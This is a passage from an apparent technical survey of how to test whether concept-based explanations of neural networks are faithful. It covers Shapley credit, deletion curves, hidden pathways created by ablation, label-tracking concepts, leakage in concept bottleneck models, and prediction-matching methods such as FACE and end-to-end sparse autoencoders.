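If $v(S)$ is 1 for a negative prediction and 0 for a positive one, the complaint added first in the film review gets all the credit, so each complaint gets ½ on average, whereas ablation gave both zero. If the classifier required both complaints, the one added second would get all the credit, and each would again get ½ on average. Shapley values therefore show that both concepts contribute, but not whether either is enough alone or both are required. They also split credit among duplicates, so ten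 identical copies of an important concept would each get a tenth of its value and could all look unimportant.

Yeh and colleagues applied ConceptSHAP to four concepts from a classifier of film reviews. One concept contained harsh words such as "worst" and "awful", and another contained milder ones such as "not" and "too". Adding harsh phrases to reviews lowered the predicted rating far more than adding mild ones, but the mild concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value (0.306 against 0.280). They suspect that the mild concept identifies weakly negative reviews that the harsh one misses. A ConceptSHAP value measures how much a concept adds to the whole set's ability to predict, which can differ from how strongly the concept changes a single prediction.

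The four values sum to 0.90, but they should sum to the set's completeness, which is 0.97. This check is easy to run on any Shapley computation. Computing the values exactly requires evaluating every subset of concepts, so when there are more than a few, people usually sample random orderings of the concepts.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots accuracy as concepts are removed, most important first. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, 30%, 10% and 10% as four concepts are removed. The area under the curve is 0.39 and the area over it is 0.61. Removing the same concepts in the reverse order might give 100%, 100%, 90%, 60% and 10%, with an area over the curve of 0.24. Both curves end at 10% because no concepts remain, but their areas differ, so the area depends on the ranking as well as on the concepts.

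Bhusal and colleagues report the area over the deletion curve, so higher is better, while other papers report the area under it. Either number is more informative when compared with the results of removing the concepts in other orders. In *COCKATIEL* (2023), which explains a language model's ratings of film reviews, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices gave a better curve than a random order and a much better one than the reverse order. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that the concepts are better than random directions.

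An insertion curve passes through hidden states that contain only the top concepts, while a deletion curve passes through states that lack them. In the film review with two complaints, the prediction turns negative after the first insertion but turns positive only after the second deletion, so the two curves together show that the complaints are redundant. When there is only one concept to remove gradually, the second curve adds nothing because, as *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out, the insertion path is the deletion path run backwards.

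### When contributions add up

It would be convenient if each concept had one contribution and the contributions added up to the output. Kůr and colleagues work out when this happens. Let $\gamma(s) = g(D(s))$ be a single output, such as a class logit, as a function of the concept scores, and let $b = \gamma(0)$ be the output with no concepts. They compare three definitions of concept $i$'s contribution:

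$$\begin{aligned}
\text{insertion:}\quad & \gamma(s_i \text{ alone}) - b \\
\text{occlusion:}\quad & \gamma(s) - \gamma(s \text{ without } s_i) \\
\text{gradient times input:}\quad & s_i\, \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial s_i}(s)
\end{aligned}$$

Occlusion is zero ablation on one input, keeping the sign of the change in output. If $\gamma$ is affine, meaning that $\gamma(s) = b + \sum_i a_i s_i$ for fixed weights $a_i$, all three equal $a_i s_i$, and summing these values over $i$ and adding $b$ gives exactly the output. For a class logit, $\gamma$ is affine when the decoder is linear and the head is the network's final linear layer.

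The "acting or directing" rule is not affine. With scores of 0 or 1, it can be written as $\gamma(s) = s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$. When both complaints are present the output is 1, but insertion gives 1 + 1 = 2, while occlusion and gradient times input both give 0 + 0 = 0. Kůr and colleagues call the typical size of this mismatch (its root mean square) the additivity error and prove that

$$\text{additivity error} \;\le\; M \sqrt{E\,\lVert s \rVert^4},$$

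where $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\gamma$ can change. If every review contains both complaints, $M$ is 1 and the bound is 2, twice the actual error. In their ResNet-50 tests, affine decoders had no additivity error beyond rounding. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the total error was hundreds of times too large or worse, so it makes more sense to add up the contributions and measure the mismatch directly. The total error relative to the original network is at most the recovery error plus the additivity error.

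Converting logits to probabilities makes $\gamma$ nonaffine even at the last layer. Suppose two concepts each add 4 to the logit difference between two classes. With both concepts present, the probability of the favoured class is 99.97%. Removing one leaves 98.2%, and removing both leaves 50%. The concepts look redundant in probabilities even though removing either one lowers the logit difference by 4. Measuring logits as well as probabilities reveals this kind of redundancy without searching over sets of concepts. It doesn't help with a real "or" rule in the layers after the split, because removing one concept may not change the logit either.

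### Hidden states that never occur naturally

Ablation can create a hidden state that no real input would produce. If bad acting and an annoyed tone always occur together, a review with only one of them is unfamiliar, and the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary reviews. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue for abandoning deletion tests altogether, both for this reason and because nobody knows which replacement value removes a concept completely and leaves the others alone.

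In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that the problem is widespread. Swapping single coordinates between natural hidden states will eventually produce unnatural ones unless each coordinate's range is independent of the others. They also show that SAE reconstructions differ measurably from natural hidden states, so the baseline can be unnatural before anyone removes a concept.

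Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect the later layers' output. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, a small network has a unit that computes $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$ from a hidden state with four entries. The natural states of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, those of class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and the unit outputs zero for all four. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B state becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, the unit's output rises to 0.5, and the network predicts A. On this input, the prediction changed only because of a unit that outputs zero on every natural input, although the experiment seems to confirm that the direction controls the class.

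This can't happen if the map from concept scores to logits is affine, because each concept's contribution then doesn't depend on the other concepts' scores. Ablation just before the final linear layer is therefore fairly safe from hidden pathways, and the risk grows with the number of nonlinear layers after the split.

One precaution is to discard ablated states that lie far from natural ones, but Liu and Chen (2026) give reason to doubt such filters in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. They found that distance from the normal distribution of activations was unreliable at identifying these interventions, and distance to the nearest natural state often did worse than chance. Some planted pathways responded to small, ordinary-looking changes, while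 genuine successes often needed larger ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the first of these measures to flag states, and treats a flagged state as harmful if the effect is large.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same prediction, then checked how much of the effect disappeared. The test detected planted pathways well if they pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but missed nearly all of those in which only the combination of activations was unusual. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their range. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed pathways that depend on unusual combinations. The interventions also moved information between inputs instead of setting concept scores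 to zero, so the result may not carry over to concept ablation.

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that pulls altered hidden states toward natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model, it reduced the differences between altered and natural states without making the interventions less accurate, but they stress that it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. For deletion tests on inputs, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes other remedies, such as retraining the network on the altered inputs or filling the gap with plausible content. Retraining separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network from the one being explained.

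Kumar and Ahuja measure faithfulness without intervening on the network. They predict all the network's outputs with a linear formula that uses the concept scores and each concept's importance, and count the explanation as faithful if the predictions are close. Their measure fell as they replaced more of the concepts with random ones, unlike two earlier measures based on reconstruction. They didn't run this check on deletion tests, which might pass it too. A formula that only has to fit natural inputs can't separate causes such as "directing" from correlates such as "weather", which is a good reason to keep ablation despite its problems.

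## Telling a used concept from a class label or a frequent feature

Ablation shows when the head ignores a concept, because removing that concept doesn't change the predictions. It misses label-tracking concepts, whose scores give little information beyond the predicted class. Removing one changes the predictions a lot, so it can look like the best concept in the set.

### Frequent features without effect

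AG-News contains news articles in four equally large classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Zhao and colleagues used the concept model of Yeh and colleagues, which they call ConceptSHAP, to extract ten concepts from a BERT classifier of these articles. One concept had the keywords "one, two, gt, new, cl, lt, first, world, mo, last", and removing it changed the predictions by 0.000 on average. "gt" and "lt" are probably left over from the HTML codes for > and <. The training objective favors concepts that lie close to the hidden states of real articles, and a direction common to articles of all classes can satisfy this objective without helping to tell the classes apart.

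A tiny global effect is strong evidence that the model doesn't use a frequent feature. If a concept is active in 80% of articles and its global effect is below 0.0005, its conditional effect is below 0.0007. The same global effect would be much weaker evidence if the concept were rare.

Before discarding concepts that appear useless, it's worth testing the effect of removing them all at once, in case some can stand in for one another. Zhao and colleagues drop concepts with an effect near zero after training. Recovery accuracy in their experiments stayed the same or improved, which suggests that the dropped concepts were not redundant in this way.

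Zero ablation is misleading for one kind of frequent feature. Suppose a feature has a score of 1 on every input and adds 2 to the logit of the positive class. The score carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero lowers a probability of 95% to 72%. Replacing the score with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 1. A concept with a large effect under zero ablation and none under mean ablation is therefore acting as a constant.

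### A concept that copies the predicted class

A classifier might give half of all film reviews a 0.95 probability of being positive and the other half 0.05. An explanation of it could have a single concept, which is 1 if the classifier rates the review positive and 0 otherwise. The decoder turns a 1 into a hidden state for which the head outputs 0.95, and a 0 into one for which it outputs 0.05.

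| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovery accuracy | 100% |
| KL divergence between original and rebuilt predictions | 0 |
| Mean probability change under ablation | 0.45 |
| Label-flip rate, all inputs | 50% |
| Label-flip rate, inputs in which the concept is active | 100% |

Setting the score to zero changes the classifier's output by 0.90 on the positive half of the reviews and leaves it unchanged on the negative half, which gives the mean of 0.45. The explanation is excellent by these measures, but it is circular, because a user learns only that the classifier's positive rating of a review depends on that same rating.

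When the head is linear and there are two classes, a concept of this sort always exists. Let the difference between the two logits be $w^\top z + b$. Take $w$ as the only concept direction, with the score $s = w^\top z$, and decode with $\hat z = s\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$. Then

$$w^\top \hat z + b \;=\; s + b \;=\; w^\top z + b,$$

so the rebuilt network gives exactly the original probabilities on every input. The score is just the logit difference minus a constant. With $C$ classes, $C-1$ directions are enough. An objective that rewards only recovery and impact therefore gives the training no reason to look for anything more informative. A penalty on reconstruction error helps somewhat, since a few directions usually leave much of the hidden state unexplained.

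### Signs of label tracking in the news classifier

The most influential ConceptSHAP concept on AG-News had an effect of 0.134 and keywords such as "apple", "NASA" and "Microsoft". Zhao and colleagues' own method, HI-Concept, adds a reward for impact. Its top concept had an effect of 0.130 and keywords such as "bush", "eu" and "china". The ConceptSHAP concept resembles the class Sci/Tech, and the HI-Concept one resembles the class World.

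The effect sizes are also about what we would expect from concepts that just copy a class label. Suppose a concept is active only in the articles of one class, which make up a quarter of the total, and removing it shifts all the probability to another class. In those articles, two of the four class probabilities change by 1, so the average change per class is 0.5. The average over all articles is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This comparison assumes that the reported effects are averaged over classes. Even then it's only suggestive, because a concept that is a genuine reason for predicting Sci/Tech could have an effect of the same size.

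The layer comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) found that most concepts from BERT's last layer matched one class each, but at layer 9 the classes were mixed. One layer 9 concept combined "government", "internet", "security", "bomb" and "baseball", and another combined "china", "billion" and "people".

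The average effect was about 0.150 at layers 3, 6 and 9 and about 0.058 at layer 12, so concepts that mix classes can have a large effect. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, however, because the earlier layers had a hidden state for every token and the last layer had one for the whole article. Zhao and colleagues recommend the last layer because its keywords are more coherent. But coherence scores measure how often keywords occur together, and the typical words of one news section often occur together, so concepts that track the label may score higher.

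They also tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts. Five gave the largest effect, which they attribute to there being four classes. Their method exempts one concept from the impact reward, which leaves four rewarded concepts, one for each class. Ten concepts gave better recovery accuracy, and training failed with 50 or 100. Label tracking would produce a peak near the number of classes, but an average over concepts also falls when extra concepts add little effect.

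### Checks for label tracking

Most of these checks need only the concept scores and the network's outputs.

1. Measure how much the score varies within one predicted class. The share of its variance that the predicted class $\hat y$ accounts for is

   $$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[s \mid \hat y]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} .$$

The share of a concept score's variance that lies between predicted classes is 1 for a concept that copies the class label. If "directing" is active in 40% of reviews rated negative and 10% of those rated positive, with equal numbers of each, the share is 0.12. A baseline is needed when there are many classes, because with 200 classes and 1,000 images, even a score unrelated to the class gives about 0.20 on average. Shuffling the predicted classes among the inputs and recomputing the share gives an estimate of this baseline.

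2. Test whether the score is informative about the output once the class is known. The predicted class follows from the probabilities $p$, so the mutual information between score and output splits into two parts:

   $$I(s;p) = I(s;\hat y) + I(s;p \mid \hat y).$$

A copy of the class with random noise added varies within each class, but the noise is unrelated to the probabilities, so the second part stays at zero. A copy of the logit passes this check because it tracks the network's confidence. Predicting the score from the logits alone can catch this case. If the fit is near-perfect, the concept may only restate the output.

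3. Count the classes in which the concept is active and raises the logit. Stripes can speak for both "zebra" and "tiger", while a copy of one class appears only there. In FaCT, an image classifier with built-in concepts, all classes draw on the same concepts by design.

4. Repeat the extraction at an earlier layer, where the network has done less of the work of separating the classes. The price is a head with more nonlinear layers, which makes ablation harder to interpret.

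5. Train the same network on randomly reassigned labels and explain its predictions for the training inputs. It can only memorise them, so no general property of the inputs explains the classes. The label copy would get the same 100% and 0.45 as before, because these numbers depend only on the predictions. If real concepts also do as well on this network as on the original, their scores are not evidence of meaningful reasons.

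6. Run the whole procedure on an untrained network. Concepts that look just as good there may come from the inputs or the architecture instead of anything the network learned.

### What untrained networks reveal

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the last of these checks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They adapted it from a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

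To measure readability, a language model described each feature from the text that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. Features from trained and random networks did about equally well for the largest Pythia model, but those from random networks did worse for the smallest models. In a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, the model's judgments were hardly better than chance.

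A random network still preserves information about which word it received, which is enough to produce a readable feature. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", and another from a randomised model was active on "tasks". A trained model had a feature for economic development that was active on phrases such as "Development Authority". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but not of random ones, so this measure distinguished trained from random models, which the readability scores did not.

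They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. A feature that also appears in an untrained network can still be a reason for a trained network's prediction, as a feature for the word "awful" may be when the network classifies a film review. The control shows only that a feature's readable name is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

### Label leakage in concept bottleneck models

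Researchers have studied label tracking most closely in concept bottleneck models, which have concepts built in. People annotate the training inputs with named concepts, an encoder learns to predict the annotations, and a head predicts the class from the concept scores. In joint training the two parts learn together by minimising

$$\lambda \cdot \text{concept error} + \text{class error}.$$

A concept's score can carry information beyond the concept itself that helps to predict the class. Researchers call this leakage, and it means that the named concepts may not fully explain the prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

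*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the concern about leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how graded scores leak information. In their experiment, as described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even with only two concepts active.

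Suppose the two concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". An 8 might score 0.03 on "is a 3" and a 1 might score 0.001. Both scores correctly mean "no", but the difference leaks information that helps the head tell the 8 from the 1. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 removes this leak. Even so, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digits than one might expect.

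Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in the score $s_i$ with the information in the true annotation $c_i$. With $H(y)$ for the entropy of the class, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(s_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the "directing" example, the true property carries 0.09 bits about a class with an entropy of 1 bit. If the "directing" score were a copy of the class, it would carry the full bit, and its leakage would be 0.91. A second metric, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two concept scores carry about each other than the true concepts do.

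Leakage can occur even when accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that had 100% concept and class accuracy on an artificial image dataset. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a head trained on the true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. The second model's head had relied on information in the concept scores other than the concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, and across eight dataset settings the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

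In another of their experiments, the class was 1 if either of two concepts was present, like the review that is negative if the acting or the directing is bad. When $\lambda$ was small, the first concept's score was distributed more like the class than like the concept. Leakage also tended to increase when they left out relevant concepts (in 14 of 15 comparisons) or used a linear head for a nonlinear task (in 7 of 9). Explanations of trained networks may also be prone to leakage, since they often have to reproduce complicated predictions from a few concepts.

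Discovered concepts have no annotations, so the reference term $I(c_i;y)$ can't be computed directly. Parisini and colleagues omit this term for models whose concepts are vectors, but the resulting measure has no natural zero, because even a concept that encodes only its intended property is informative about the class. One remedy would be to name the concept, have people label a few hundred inputs for the named property, and estimate the reference term from those labels. When explaining a trained network, $y$ should be the predicted class.

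Other measures differ mainly in how they estimate the excess information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* trains one linear classifier on the predicted concepts and one on the true concepts, then compares how well they predict the class. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested an information-based measure mostly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to make the estimate.

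A low leakage score does not mean that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four designs, each trained once:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (concepts as vectors) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic concepts) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
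| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM's leakage score is near zero because the model predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts, so a leakage measure needs to be paired with an ablation test.

### Causal debiasing

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address a different kind of contamination, in which a concept's annotation reflects the surroundings. They use CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotations for 312 concepts. In one photograph, an annotator marked a Pelagic cormorant's back and upper tail as definitely green, apparently because of the image's colour and reflections, although the species averages for these concepts are only 0.12 and 0.07.

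In their model, the annotation $c$ is the sum of a part $d$ that depends on the species $y$ and a part $h(u)$ that depends on the context $u$. If the context is independent of the species, averaging within a species leaves

$$E[c \mid y] = E[d \mid y] + \text{constant}.$$

The method trains a network to predict this average from the photograph, then predicts the species from the result. The label serves as an instrumental variable, meaning it is related to the cause of interest but not to the confounder. For the cormorant, the method gave 0.11 for a green back and 0.16 for a green upper tail. The share of photographs with the right species among the top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

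Averaging annotations within each class addresses noisy annotations, but it doesn't stop concepts from tracking the class label and may make them track it more closely. Every photograph of a species gets the same target, so the species accounts for all of the target's variance. Concepts trained on these averages would probably predict the class better even if they didn't explain it better, so the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. Even a bird that really differs from the rest of its species gets the species average. Averaging also doesn't remove context that depends on the species, such as the water around ducks.

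### Reasons that belong to one class

A network can base its predictions on a concept that is tied to a single class. Espinosa Zarlenga gives scales as an example of a concept that a classifier needs to recognise reptiles. In a dataset of reptiles and furry mammals, a "scales" score would barely vary within either class and would add almost no information once the class was known. It would fail several of the checks above even if the network classified the animals by scales alone, so failing them is a reason to investigate a concept rather than discard it.

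To tell whether a concept tracks a property or only copies the predicted class, researchers can test it on inputs where the property and the prediction don't match. The network's mistakes are a convenient source of these. If the network mistakes a photograph of a lizard for a mammal, a concept that tracks scales scores high, while one that copies the "reptile" prediction scores low. A pangolin, which is a mammal with scales, provides the same test if the network classifies it correctly. If the data contain no such cases, researchers can create them by editing images.

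Espinosa Zarlenga also defends leakage more generally, arguing that annotated concepts are rarely complete and that a model without leakage must then be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a model designed to prevent leakage classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well. It was trained with an extra term that rewards correct predictions when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs this model weighted most heavily for a species were also in the leak-free model's top five. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. Two leak-free models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5.

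Judging by the largest weights, the named concepts therefore seem to keep their role in this model. But much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the 500 unnamed activations, whose combined influence can be large even if each weight is small. Ablating them as a group would measure how much of a prediction the named concepts don't explain.

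## Training concepts to reproduce the model's predictions

Concepts trained only to reconstruct a network's hidden states can miss information that the prediction head uses. One fix is to add an output-matching term to the training loss, which penalizes any difference between the original prediction and the head's prediction from the reconstructed hidden state. The network stays fixed, so training can lower this penalty only by changing the concepts or the decoder.

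### Training for completeness

The completeness of a set of concepts depends on the best prediction that anyone could make from their scores. Yeh and colleagues search for that prediction with a decoder $D$, a small neural network with 500 hidden units that turns concept scores into a hidden state for the original head. Accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips, which makes it hard to optimize. They therefore train the decoder and the concept directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ together on the log-probability of the correct class:

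$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_m,\,D}\; E[\log q_y] + R(c).$$

Here $q_y$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct label $y$ when it runs on the rebuilt hidden state. The regularizer $R$ is there to make the concepts readable:

$$R(c) = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k}\sum_{z \in T_k} z \cdot c_k \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k .$$

$T_k$ contains the $K$ image patches or text fragments whose hidden states lie closest to concept $k$, where $K$ is half the average class size. The $\lambda_1$ term rewards concepts that lie close to real examples, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes concepts that point in similar directions.

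They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, with labels that depended on only five. Volunteers looked at the ten patches closest to each discovered concept and picked the shape that the patches had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. Removing the prediction term from the objective lowered completeness a great deal, but the volunteers didn't judge concepts trained without it, so their success may be due as much to the regularizer as to the prediction term.

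The penalty on similar directions is weak. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts and then discarded 17 as near-duplicates. The penalty is an average over 2,415 pairs of concepts, so a single duplicate hardly changes it.

A more serious problem is that a flexible decoder can compute the class from the concept scores and then output a typical hidden state for that class. The head would then only recover the class that the decoder had already computed. High completeness therefore shows that the scores contain enough information, but not that the head combines the concepts as the decoder does. The phrases that Yeh and colleagues added to film reviews are better evidence on this point, because changing the input bypasses the decoder.

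The loss also uses true labels, so it rewards a rebuilt hidden state for correcting the network's mistakes. Replacing the label with the network's own probabilities $p$ fixes this. The loss is then

$$-\sum_c p_c \log q_c \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the original prediction. The concepts can't change $H(p)$, so minimizing this loss means minimizing the KL divergence.

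### Adding a KL term to matrix factorization

Bhusal and colleagues add this divergence to non-negative matrix factorization. With hidden states $Z$, concept scores $S$ and concept directions $U$, their method FACE solves

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; U \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z - SU \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the head computes $p$ from $Z$ and $q$ from $SU$. The usual update rules for NMF can't handle a term that depends on the head, so they use projected gradient descent:

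1. Run the head on $SU$ and compute the loss.
2. Move $S$ and $U$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Set any negative entries to zero, and repeat until the loss barely changes.

The loss provably never rises if the steps are short enough, but the experiments use Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes that the proof doesn't cover. The search can also end in a poor solution, so the starting point matters. For the ImageNet class "Golf", starting from a decomposition of $Z$ gave a KL divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92, while random starting values gave 1.49 and 0.39.

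The theoretical case for the KL term is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two probability distributions can differ:

$$\text{total variation distance} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

The inequality holds for any reconstruction, so the strength of FACE's guarantee depends on how low a divergence it reaches. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE's average divergence of 0.220 limits the average distance to 0.33, so up to a third of the probability could still move to other classes. CRAFT's average divergence of 0.240 gives a similar limit of 0.35. On CelebA, the limit falls from 0.23 with CRAFT to 0.10 with FACE, a much more useful guarantee.

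The table compares CRAFT (left of each arrow) with FACE (right), both with 25 concepts per class.

| Network and dataset | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.451 → 0.497 | 0.240 → 0.220 | 0.752 → 0.891 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.457 → 0.462 | 0.600 → 0.458 | 0.691 → 0.894 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.498 → 0.375 | 0.110 → 0.021 | 0.604 → 0.635 |
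| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.191 → 0.180 | 0.400 → 0.221 | 0.646 → 0.882 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.192 → 0.166 | 0.793 → 0.296 | 0.571 → 0.905 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.247 → 0.156 | 0.160 → 0.022 | 0.592 → 0.649 |

FACE also had the best insertion score in all six cases, between 0.969 and 0.978. Its reconstruction error was always higher than ICE's, which Bhusal and colleagues expect because FACE gives up some reconstruction accuracy for better predictions. But FACE reconstructed better than CRAFT in four of the six cases, which this trade-off can't explain. CRAFT minimizes only reconstruction error, so if both methods worked on the same hidden states, CRAFT must have stopped short of the best fit. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from better optimization.

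The deletion score also needs careful interpretation, because it measures the average drop from the rebuilt network's starting accuracy. For the COCO class "Train", CRAFT's rebuilt network starts at 40%, which caps its score at 0.38, while a network that starts at 100% can reach 0.96. Because the score is averaged over five COCO classes, this class alone could account for 0.12 of the 0.20 gap between CRAFT and FACE on ResNet-34. On CelebA, no method's average score can exceed about 0.72, because the head assigns even a blank hidden state to one of the four classes, so all images of that class are still classified correctly.

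Closer matches to the model's predictions don't always come with better deletion scores. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the KL divergence fell by 8% and the deletion score rose by 0.14. On CelebA, the divergence fell by 81% but the score rose by only 0.03, partly because its ceiling is lower there. When Bhusal and colleagues penalized differences between logits instead of probabilities, the KL divergence on ImageNet was 0.315, worse than CRAFT's 0.240, but the deletion score was 0.824, better than CRAFT's 0.752.

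### How heavily to weight the predictions

Bhusal and colleagues varied $\lambda$ over many orders of magnitude. On ImageNet and COCO, they report that a weight of about $10^{-5}$ improved the insertion and deletion scores and that weights above about $10^3$ made both fall sharply. On ImageNet, large weights also reduced accuracy on the rebuilt hidden states. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to about $10^5$. The effect also varied by class. "Church" and "Chainsaw" were sensitive to large weights, while "Parachute" was stable across almost the whole range.

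They suggest that large weights favor the predictions too much at the expense of reconstruction. But the predictions got worse as well. On 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-34, the average KL divergence was:

| $\lambda$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 0.302 |
| $0.1$ | 0.420 |
| $1$ | 0.476 |
| $10^{5}$ | 1.744 |
| $10^{15}$ | 1.867 |

A perfect search could never produce this pattern. Let $R$ and $K$ be the reconstruction term and the KL divergence of the best solution for weight $\lambda$, and let $R'$ and $K'$ be those for a larger weight $\lambda'$. Each solution is the best for its own weight, so

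$$R + \lambda K \le R' + \lambda K' \quad\text{and}\quad R' + \lambda' K' \le R + \lambda' K .$$

Adding the two gives $(\lambda' - \lambda)(K' - K) \le 0$, so $K'$ can't exceed $K$. The rising divergence means the search missed the best solution. Bhusal and colleagues mention that optimization is difficult when there are many classes, which is the better explanation. The drop at large weights therefore doesn't show that matching predictions closely is harmful in itself.

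At the low end of the table, $\lambda = 10^{-25}$, the KL term is effectively absent, yet the divergence is the same as at $10^{-5}$, the weight the paper recommends for ImageNet. This divergence is also higher than CRAFT's 0.240, and no run in the sweep reaches the 0.220 reported in the main comparison. FACE clearly scores better than CRAFT, but it is unclear from these results whether the KL term is the reason. A run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged would help test this.

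### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

In a language model, the head can consist of many layers, and a small error in the hidden state can grow or vanish on the way to the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction term altogether. Their end-to-end SAE replaces the hidden state at one layer of GPT-2 small, and its loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions of the next token plus a penalty on the total size of the scores. At the middle layer, they compared three SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

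| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (trained on reconstruction) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the standard one. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably reduce this difference. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, because every step has to run the language model.

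A standard SAE can use hundreds of features to represent variation that has little effect on the model's predictions. At a later layer, the standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed away from the direction of greatest variance in the hidden states. An SAE trained on predictions and later layers had only two features there. Braun and colleagues then replaced the hidden state's value along the direction of greatest variance with the value from other text, at every position except the first. The predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01.

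### Another route to the same output

The end-to-end SAE matched the model's predictions but reconstructed the hidden states much worse, both at its own layer and at every later one. Braun and colleagues worried that the reconstructed hidden states might lead to the same output through different computations. For instance, an SAE could learn a feature that triggers a later-layer transformation the model normally uses for something else. The features would then explain the altered network rather than the original one.

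Part of the difference was due to scale. The end-to-end SAE's hidden states were on average 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 rescales the hidden state before each layer uses it, so a short vector can still give the right prediction. When length was corrected for, the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions looked much better, but they were still less accurate than the standard SAE's.

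To keep the computation closer to the original, Braun and colleagues added the reconstruction error at all later layers to the loss:

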